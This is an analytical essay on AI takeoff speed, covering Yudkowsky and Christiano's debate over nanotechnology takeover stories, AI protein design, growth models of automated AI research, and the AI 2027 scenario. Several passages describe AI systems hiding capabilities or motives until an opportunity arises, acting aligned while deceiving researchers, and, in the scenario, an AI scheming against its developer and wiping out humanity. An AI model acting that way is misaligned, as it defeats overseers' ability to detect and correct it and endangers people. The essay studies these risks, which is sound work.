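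Those bits are useful only if they depend on the thing one wants to know. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist, examines the webcam example. Two apples half a meter apart attract each other, but the force is billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze, so a webcam can't detect it. A video of them falling side by side would even count slightly against the idea that masses attract each other, because it would show them falling straight down, not toward each other. More footage adds little, because frame 2,001 is nearly the same as the 2,000 before it. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s, but he needed a very heavy ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. The physicist illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and grass, then revealed that both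 were computer graphics made with software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

One commenter replied that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind good enough at mathematics, so a superintelligence would consider it without special evidence. This would support Yudkowsky's literal claim, which was only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses, but an engineer also needs to know which hypothesis is true.

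The physicist admits that a real AI would be far less constrained than one with two pictures, since it could read everything scientists have published. Yudkowsky's humans do something similar when they learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. His story therefore relies on others having already done the right experiments. This assumption is reasonable for well-studied parts of physics but doubtful for a technology nobody has built. A superintelligence could simulate such a technology, but it would need measurements to check whether the simulation was accurate.

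### Proteins designed by AI

Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding, and that he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2. The program did replace a great deal of laboratory work, but DeepMind trained it on protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. It therefore also shows that a successful calculation can depend on many earlier experiments.

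More recent systems have produced designs as well as predictions. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), OpenAI and the biosecurity startup Red Queen Bio asked GPT-5 to improve a standard method of copying DNA. The model suggested changes, scientists tried them and reported the results, and the model suggested more. The method eventually became 79 times as efficient. An OpenAI researcher described this as a new improvement but not a fundamental breakthrough. Each round had to wait for people to do the laboratory work, and Axios says this is why AI has advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics.

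In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, describes the main experiment. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach. GPT-6.2 wrote programs that designed small proteins to fit. A specialised model supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and other specialised models helped choose the best candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of these proteins, and 35 (11 percent) showed signs of binding to their targets. Eighteen of the 35 were designed for one target, and only one was for another.

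GPT-6.2 did better when it wrote new sequences for existing proteins, though the results again depended heavily on the target:

| Target | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDM2 | 88 | 75 | 85% |
| IL-4Rα (antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| VEGF-A | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| PD-1 | 59 | 8 | 14% |

These tests measured only binding. Nobody yet knows whether the proteins are stable, attach to things they shouldn't, or would do anything useful in a body. In the main experiment, nearly nine out of ten designs failed even though software had helped select them. OpenAI had warned in 2025, in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, that judging protein models by computer alone is "often of limited value".

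Laboratories can save time by testing many designs at once. If each has an 11 percent chance of binding and the chances are independent, a batch of 20 has a 90 percent chance of containing at least one that binds. Better simulation also saves time, because fewer designs need testing. But a test that depends on the result of an earlier one still has to wait for it. The formula Gwern used for human supervision also applies here. If physical tests take up a fifth of a project, infinitely fast thinking makes the whole project only five times faster.

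In the nanotechnology story, the AI has few chances to test anything before its machines have to work, so its untested designs must be very reliable. Suppose a machine needs ten new parts, all of which must work the first time. If each untested part has an 85 percent chance of working, the machine has a 20 percent chance. At 11 percent per part, the machine's chance is about one in four billion, and at 99 percent it is 90 percent. A superintelligence might reach 99 percent, or find a design that works even when some parts fail, so this arithmetic doesn't rule the story out. But it does suggest that AI will design many useful things with a laboratory's help before it can design complicated ones without it.

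### An AI that nobody built up to

Yudkowsky answers technical objections to the nanotechnology story by calling it a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much. He isn't predicting that it would choose this method, since something smarter than he is would presumably find a better one. Some readers nevertheless take the example as a forecast. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical review of the chemistry, presents it as an answer to how a malevolent AI would make sure it destroyed humanity.

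If nanotechnology turned out to require decades of experiments, Yudkowsky could no longer use it as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, but a superintelligence might still win in some other way. This defence doesn't answer Christiano, because such a bound doesn't show what will exist before a superintelligence does.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, most without much argument. He accepts that Yudkowsky's story would happen if someone were "magically given an extraordinarily powerful AI" and failed to align it, but he thinks the story is very unlikely in reality. He expects that before any AI can decisively overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research.

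A commenter on the post added that such stories should be about the first AI able to take over, which would be much less capable than the one Yudkowsky describes. A writer who keeps the more capable AI has to explain how people controlled every AI up to that level and then failed to control the next one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used a less capable AI, called Sable, in a story they published in 2025.

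The original story could still hold if earlier AIs were also capable but hid it while they waited for a better opportunity. Christiano replied that training works against this. Developers score an AI's results on tasks and adjust it toward whatever scored well, so training favours a version that does its best over one that holds back. Developers should therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can develop nanotechnology.

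This argument is strong for abilities that developers train for and can score, but weaker for abilities that nobody tests. It also doesn't cover motives, since an AI can do impressive work while hiding what it wants. A commenter pointed out that training is far from a perfect selection process, and that many powerful AIs might arrive at hiding as a strategy.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what people can learn from weaker AI. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a lot from it, but like MIRI he thinks many problems won't show up until AI is dangerous. He gives the example of an AI that changes its behavior to look better aligned than it is. If this problem appears about midway through the sequence of problems, roughly half the others will first appear after AI has begun deceiving the people who study it.

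Christiano answered that researchers can deliberately produce and study such deception in advance. He agreed that people must succeed on the first critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of confusing this with being unable to learn from earlier tries. He also saw no reason to expect a single leap from safe training to dangerous use, because developers keep training AI as its ability gradually rises. A large engineering project would probably consist of many smaller tasks that AIs had practised separately, with many people involved at first.

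### Lesser weapons before nanotechnology

Overpowering humanity probably doesn't require nanotechnology. An AI might manage it with hacking, persuasion and existing weapons. If AI improves gradually, it should be able to use these easier methods before it can build nanotechnology. AI's progress in biology fits this order so far. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins in 2020, GPT-5 improved a laboratory method in 2025, and GPT-6.2 designed simple binding proteins in 2026. These tasks are all far easier than designing a machine that copies itself.

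But only one of the two outcomes Christiano describes is reassuring. If a weaker AI kills everyone in a more boring way, Yudkowsky was wrong mainly about the method. People are safer only if the earlier AIs are too weak to overpower them, or if people can control those AIs and use them to prepare for stronger ones.

If the order were reversed, and AI could build nanotechnology before it could do much else that was dangerous or useful, an attack would surprise a world with no defence against it, and everyone would die suddenly, as in Yudkowsky's story. But this order would not show that the AI's goals would lead it to attack. Earlier AI, though too weak to change the world, might still have helped researchers learn how to give AI the right goals.

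### Usefulness elsewhere before rapid self-improvement

Christiano thought Yudkowsky expected AI to improve itself extremely fast before it could make superhuman contributions to any other field, including alignment research. Christiano still held the view from his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" that AI would gradually get better at improving itself.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* uses the argument from human evolution to predict a much shorter interval. Once developers build an AI with general intelligence and the ability to do science, it is likely to outperform people by a wide margin, immediately or very quickly. There would then be almost no period when the AI was useful but not yet far more capable than people.

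By late 2026 AI was writing software, proving theorems and helping to design proteins, without having improved itself explosively. But the need for experiments, which counts against the nanotechnology story, supports Yudkowsky on this point, because much AI research runs entirely on computers, while someone has to make and test a protein. AI could therefore get very far ahead in AI research while its contributions to medicine or physical defences were still held up by laboratory work.

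Of the three orders in Christiano's reply, this one would help the original story most if it were reversed. If an AI inside one company improved itself from ordinary to overwhelming ability within days, the versions in between would exist too briefly to change anything. It would hardly matter that lesser weapons are easier to build than nanotechnology, because the AI would be capable of both almost at once. A weaker version could have helped with safety, but nobody would have had time to use it. Physical experiments might still rule out nanotechnology, but the AI could use another method, as Yudkowsky's lower-bound defence allows.

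### Help with safety before danger

Christiano expected AI to be able to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time it could double that pace, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. Self-improvement would then bring both dangerous AI and alignment solutions closer.

Whether this helps depends on which kind of research gains more. Suppose that, at today's pace, dangerous AI is *C* years away and the necessary safety research would take *S* years. If AI makes capability research *a* times faster and safety research *b* times faster, the safety work finishes in time only if

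*S*/*b* < *C*/*a*.

With *C* = 10 and *S* = 8, safety research finishes two years early without AI's help. If AI makes both kinds of research four times faster, safety research finishes only six months early. If AI makes capability research four times faster and safety research three times faster, safety research finishes two months late.

Capability research could well gain more from AI than alignment research, because it is easier to score, and the 2026 studies of AI as a safety researcher found AI strongest on problems with clear scores. Companies also decide how much of their AI's time to spend on each. A commenter on Christiano's post was very unsure whether companies would turn to alignment when the time came. Christiano thought companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they would not be forced to solve it until it was too late.

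Yudkowsky doubted, as he had in 2012, that people could tell whether an AI's help was any good. Christiano thought this was probably wrong, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one in virtually every field. But a flaw in safety research may stay hidden until an AI is powerful enough to exploit it.

Yudkowsky argued that even good advice from a safe AI wouldn't be enough. About two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, he said, five others will be able to, so someone must use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops all of them. His example is destroying every graphics chip in the world, though he says he doesn't advocate this. He thought any AI strong enough for such an act would itself be dangerous, so he saw no way for weak AI to solve the problem. Christiano replied that no single act has to be decisive. He argued that well-aligned AI could lower the risk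 by improving alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow.

If AI became able to overpower people before it could give useful help with safety, perhaps because it was brilliant at manipulation but mediocre at research, a fatal ending would be more likely. The takeover could still happen slowly, in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. Christiano thought this order unlikely, because companies mainly train AI to do research and development and build their tools for that purpose. He expected AI to become superhuman at research around the same time as at persuasion, possibly earlier.

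### How long the stage in between might last

Despite this objection, Christiano thought there was a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for people to resist. He also doubted that there would be a clear alarm beforehand, or that people would respond sensibly to one. He saw very little chance that humanity would keep control if an extremely powerful unaligned AI were running in a computing center.

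He also expected the intermediate stage to be short. He thought AI was more likely to take years than decades to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable, with "a real chance that it's months". Even a world where AI only does research and one full of AI-controlled military robots might be less than a year apart.

So Christiano could be right about the order of arrival, and people could still have little time to benefit from it. A few months might be enough for thousands of AIs to run short experiments on known safety problems, but would be too short to see how an AI behaves over a year of independent work.

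## Equations for the feedback loop: growth models from 2023 to 2026

Christiano could only guess how long AI would stay useful without being overwhelming. Growth models, which economists developed to study how research raises output, make it possible to calculate an estimate from explicit assumptions about which work AI takes over first, how much this speeds up research, and what still limits it. A reader who doubts an assumption can change it and see whether the result still holds.

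### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that businesses could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they tried. Even reaching the starting point would be a huge change. About half of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual output paid for labor, so a fifth of the work was worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson estimated that AI in 2023 could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks.

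Davidson's model treats takeoff as a distance that developers cover at some speed. The distance is measured in effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of the software. If a better algorithm lets a company train the same AI with half as many chips, effective compute has doubled. Davidson guessed that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20 percent of them, though he considered anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. Companies can increase effective compute by spending more on chips, designing better ones and improving their software.

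A rough calculation assumed that AI would not help its developers and that effective compute would grow tenfold every two years, which gave a takeoff of eight years. A fuller model that included more of the obstacles human researchers face raised this to 12 years. When Davidson let AI take over research tasks as it improved, takeoff shortened to five years. He then ran the model many times with randomly drawn assumptions. Half of the takeoffs took less than about three years, a tenth took under 0.8 years, and a tenth took over 12.5 years. His best guess was that superintelligence would follow within a year of full automation.

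Davidson explicitly assumed that AI research is probably somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In model runs where the difference is large, AI already does most AI research by the time it can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, so it quickly becomes able to do the rest. Including this possibility shortened the median takeoff from about four years to three. Someone who expects AI research to be harder to automate than ordinary office work should therefore expect a slower takeoff, but not a drastically slower one.

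The model is now mainly of historical interest, as newer ones have replaced it. Its median date for full automation was 2043. It assumed that enough computing power would have produced human-level AI even with the algorithms of 2020, and it left out training data and the delay between developing an AI and putting it to use. The newer models include the AI Futures Model of 2026, by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues, and one by Davidson and three co-authors. Davidson's newer model starts from AI that can do research as well as a person and follows software efficiency from there, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

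### The last few tasks

Models of gradual automation tend to speed up sharply near the end, and a much simpler calculation shows why. Suppose AI does a share *f* of research tasks in no time at all, and people do the rest at their usual pace. A project that used to take a year now takes 1 − *f* years, so research runs

1 / (1 − *f*)

times faster. This is the formula Gwern used for human supervision, with an infinitely fast AI and a human share that keeps shrinking.

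| Share of tasks automated | Speed of research |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If the automated share rises by ten percentage points a year, research takes five years to reach twice its original pace, four more to reach ten times, and another eleven months to reach a hundred times. AI improves at the same rate throughout, but automating the last tasks speeds up research more because by then they take up all the time. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, bases its story on speed-ups of this kind, which it calls progress multipliers.

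Several things make the real curve flatter. If AI does each task a hundred times faster than a person rather than instantly, automating 99 percent of tasks makes research 50 times faster, not 100. Waiting for experiments also limits the speed-up, as it does in biology. People may also have to check what AI produces, which adds new human tasks.

The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate. Suppose AI takes over half of the remaining human work each year, so that the automated share goes from 50 to 75 to 87.5 percent. The pace of research then doubles every year, to two, four and eight times its original speed. Growth is still very fast, but the final years are no more abrupt than the first. The sudden finish therefore depends on assuming that the hardest tenth of the work takes no longer to automate than the easiest tenth.

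The formula could also be too pessimistic, since a team can change how it works. If AI can write code and analyse data with almost no human effort, researchers can do much more of both and need fewer human insights. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) points out that once AI does 95 percent of the tasks, people can put all their time into the other 5 percent, which then gets 20 times as much effort as before. This seldom produces 20 times the progress, however, because people working on the same problem duplicate each other's work.

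### Software that runs its own researchers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson focus mainly on what happens after AI can do all AI research. They hold the stock of chips fixed to see whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

They begin with a toy example in which a company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one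 before. All the doublings then fit into eight months, however many there are.

This example includes both Good's argument, that better AI means more researchers, and Thorstad's objection, that ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last.

The same loop can be written as an equation. Let *A* be the quality of the software and *L* the research effort. Then

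growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel: if λ = 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast, and if λ is smaller, they get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this gives

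growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ − β),

where *k* is another constant. If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The ratio *r* = λ/β is called the returns to research, and the dividing line is *r* = 1. When λ = 1, *r* is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done, which is why people can try to estimate it from history.

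Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. With λ = 1, this factor is

*q* = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If the first doubling takes a year and *q* is less than 1, all the doublings together take

1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*) years.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold improvement) | Time for all doublings |
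| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | no limit |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years | no limit |

The table's one-year first doubling is only an illustration. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software already doubles about every six months, and they use one month for the first doubling after full automation, which makes everything in the table happen twelve times faster. Even with *r* = 0.7, which they call a "fizzle", software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing down. They compare this very roughly to the pace at which the leading AI systems improve today, which includes gains from growing budgets and better chips. Even if the loop dies out, the year could therefore still be very eventful, and it would start with AI that can already do all of AI research.

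### How large *r* is

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. For computer algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson rely on *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), in which Sherry and Thompson found a median improvement of 28 percent a year on large problems. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. The research group Epoch AI made more careful estimates for particular fields:

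| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
| --- | --- |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these, but the 90 percent range for its estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4. At the low end, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last and there is no explosion. At the high end, each doubling takes a third less time than the last, and all the doublings together take three times as long as the first.

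Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures by judgement. Techniques that developers apply after the main training multiply the gains from better training, which might double *r*. Counting new abilities, and not only old ones achieved with less computing power, might double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. But computing power grew enormously over the years these figures cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments. Allowing for this, they lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent if computing hardware stays fixed and people don't deliberately prevent it. These adjustments are larger than the distance between 1.4 and the dividing line, so the data alone can't show which side of the line *r* falls on.

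The data also have problems. Epoch AI measured research effort in image recognition by counting the people who published papers on it, which treats all researchers as equally productive. It also measured the cost of training an AI, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running each one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of *r* for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. These put a lot of probability on *r* being above 1, but they are very uncertain and include values below 1. The essay attributes this uncertainty to poor measures of both research effort and results, and calls for experiments to reduce it.

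More elaborate models don't remove this uncertainty. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five AI company employees, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. That concern is fair and applies to every model in this field, though explicit guesses are easier to criticise than those implicit in a narrative scenario.

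Even a perfect estimate of *r* for the past might not hold after full automation. There must be some limit to what software can do on a fixed number of chips, and *r* has to fall to zero as AI approaches it. Eth and Davidson expect the limit to be far above the level of the first AI that can do all of AI research. By a common estimate, companies already train AI with roughly a hundred times as many calculations as a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, so there should be room to train it more efficiently. Eth and Davidson add that if full automation comes sooner, more of the easy improvements will be left, which makes an explosion more likely.

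### Whether more researchers need more chips

Chips matter for experiments too. A company might have a million AI researchers with good ideas and nowhere to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how serious this problem is. They combined computing power *K* and research labor *L* into a single measure of research effort, *F*:

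*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ is the weight on computing power, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, says how easily one input can replace the other. If *K* stays at 1 and both inputs have equal weight, adding researchers has very different effects at different values of σ:

| Researchers | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
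| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, the chips set a ceiling on research effort, so software progress could explode only if improvements became easier to find as the software got better, which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu think is fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and software progress explodes if *r* is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. The more easily a company can use chips in place of people, the more it will respond to such a change by buying more computing power per employee. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that chips are not much of a bottleneck.

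Another version of the analysis uses as its input the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its largest models, instead of raw computing power. A trick that improves a small model may do nothing for a big one, so as models grow, each informative experiment needs more computing power. This version gave a σ of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

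A hypothetical company shows how the same history can support both answers. Over some years, the price of computing power relative to wages falls to a tenth of what it was, and the company buys a hundred times as much of it per employee. That is a strong response to a lower price, and σ is 2 if the input is measured in computing power. But the company's largest model has also become a hundred times bigger, so a full-scale experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per employee despite the higher price, so σ is 0 if the input is measured in experiments.

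Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption practically fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they admit that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculated chip prices in another way.

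The dispute therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version this doesn't help, because companies also use the better software to build a more powerful leading model, and experiments then have to be larger to be informative.

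Eth and Davidson's better reply is that researchers can learn from experiments far smaller than full scale. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large number of AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, find bugs before running them, and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. Whitfill and Wu show that the ability to learn from small experiments makes no difference to whether there is an explosion unless AI keeps getting better at it. This is another assumption about order, since the improvement would have to come early enough to offset the shortage of chips.

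### The time it takes to go round the loop

Developers also have to train and test a new AI before it can help build the next one, and training a leading system takes months. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because companies could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times more efficient, a company might train its next AI in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve it. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months.

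Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the generation time, and he proves that software can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks to zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 rounds fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total is finite. If each round takes half as long as the last, as in Christiano's 24-month example, any number of them will fit into a fixed period. But rounds of a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on would not, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit.

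This condition is implicit in the software equation, in which every improvement feeds back instantly. In the example with *r* = 2, suppose that each round makes the software twice as good but takes at least three months. The first five rounds take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3. After 41 months, when the original equation reaches infinity, the software has doubled seven times and is 128 times as good as at the start. From then on it improves sixteenfold a year, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

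The floor has much less effect on how soon AI becomes powerful. The thousandfold improvement arrives after 3.3 years without the floor and 4.1 years with it. Nine more months would be valuable to anyone trying to prepare, but the takeoff would still be quick. A floor of one week wouldn't delay the improvement at all. Ord himself notes that even if AI only made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, each year would bring a decade of progress.

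Each round in this example doubles the software, so the generation time equals the doubling time, but Ord warns against confusing the two. If successive rounds made the software 2, 4 and 16 times better, the doubling time would shrink toward zero even though every round still took three months. Growth would be faster than any exponential but would not reach infinity in finite time. Ord also defines *r* differently from Eth and Davidson. His *r* is the exponent of *A* in the equation for how much *A* increases per unit of time, which is 1 + λ − β in the terms used above. An *r* of 2 in Eth and Davidson's notation corresponds to 1.5 in Ord's, though the dividing line is at 1 in both.

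Hardly anyone who uses these equations believes that AI will become infinitely capable. Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero, because the quick loops change only a small part of the system. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the program that feeds it tasks, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the main training takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. Ord expects growth to accelerate while automation shortens these loops, settle into a faster exponential once it can't shorten them any more, and then level off. His result is useful in practice because it shows what to measure, and he suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

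Ord also returns to Yudkowsky's question of what belongs on the vertical axis. Most of these models track efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can run, so Ord thinks "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name for what they describe. The models could understate progress, since AI can also do research on making itself more intelligent. But running unlimited copies might not produce good results in fields where nobody can score the work reliably. The evaluator METR measures AI's time horizon, which is how long a task it can complete. Even an infinite time horizon would show only that AI had become perfectly reliable at one kind of computer work.

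### Automation in one step or many

Eth and Davidson's equation starts when AI can do all of AI research. It leaves out the earlier period when AI can do only part of the research, such as half or nine-tenths, so anyone who reads it as a complete forecast skips that period.

The earlier example shows how much this omits. Suppose AI works a hundred times faster than people at any task it can do. In a one-step model, people do all the research for ten years, and then AI takes over everything at once. In a piecemeal model, AI takes over another tenth of the tasks each year, at a steady rate, and also finishes after ten years. The table gives the pace of research at the end of each year and the total research done by then, measured in years of work at the human pace.

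| Year | Pace, one step | Total research, one step | Pace, piecemeal | Total research, piecemeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 9.2 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 46.5 |

By the time AI can do everything, the piecemeal world has done more than 36 extra years of research, and its companies have had years of practice with AI researchers that were good at some things and bad at others. Anyone who measured the pace of research there, as Davidson recommends, would have seen it double by the fifth year, whereas in the one-step world they would have seen nothing unusual until the last day.

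Piecemeal automation gives a long warning, but nearly two-thirds of the extra research happens in the tenth year. People who needed that research to prepare would have only months to read it, test it and act on it.

The extra research also changes how the software loop begins. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it also leaves them fewer easy improvements to find. These effects cancel if *r* is 1. The loop starts faster than in the one-step model if *r* is higher, and more slowly if it is lower. Whether the loop then accelerates depends on *r* and on the bottlenecks, not on how automation arrived. Piecemeal automation therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, though the world would already have changed by the time one began.

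Eth and Davidson think AI will almost certainly automate most research tasks before it automates all of them, so they don't themselves expect one-step automation. They also acknowledge that the first AI able to do every task may be very expensive to run, needing thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people. Falling costs would change this within months or a few years, but people would be able to see it happening.

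Davidson's 2023 model includes the years of partial automation but leaves out several of the abilities that matter most for safety. It can estimate when AI will do as much thinking as ten billion people, but not when AI will understand its own situation or become superhuman at persuasion and deception. It also doesn't model safety research separately. Ord thinks AI-driven research would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. To test this, a modeler would need a separate equation for safety research, with its own returns and bottlenecks, and nobody has data for that yet.

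## A scenario told month by month: AI 2027

Growth models estimate how long AI takes to get from one level of ability to another, but they leave out who owns the AI and what everyone else does in the meantime. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tries to include both. Its authors are the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. To avoid leaving out steps, they wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again.

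The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 its AI agents can order a burrito but bungle many tasks. OpenBrain then concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research:

| Date | Best system | Ability | Progress multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes very quickly but fails at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
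| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outdoes the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research, with some human advice | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3's successors | Match the best human AI researchers, but much faster | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Better than any human at AI research | 50 |

The multiplier applies only to improvements in algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole improve about five times faster. If each multiplier lasts until the next one, OpenBrain makes more than nine years of ordinary algorithmic progress in the first nine months of 2027, two-thirds of it in August and September.

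Other people do react. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February, and the White House tightens OpenBrain's security. The safety team tests Agent-3 for months and finds it honest only where researchers can check its answers. Agent-3 then helps try to align Agent-4, but the attempt fails, partly because Agent-3 can't tell success from failure any better than the staff can. Agent-4 knows that its goals differ from the company's and is willing to scheme to achieve them. The scenario then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down, makes its AIs reason in English that people can monitor, and keeps control.

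### Estimating the gaps between milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain in *Takeoff Forecast* how the scenario gets from excellent coding to superintelligence so quickly. They set four milestones and estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each one to the next with no AI help and no additional computing power. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Human-only time to the next | Progress multiplier |
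| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 years | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | | 2,000 |

Four years of human work takes about ten months at five times the normal speed and two months at 25 times. The multiplier rises along the way, and the simulation gives a median of just under four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The 19 years also shrink to about four months, and the 95 years to two months.

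The figure of 19 years comes from a short calculation. Suppose it takes 10 years of research to build an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best. Total research has then grown by a factor of 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superintelligent researcher as being twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, measured in doublings of skill. They assume that each doubling of total research adds the same number of doublings of skill, so the total has to grow by 1.5 twice more:

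15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years.

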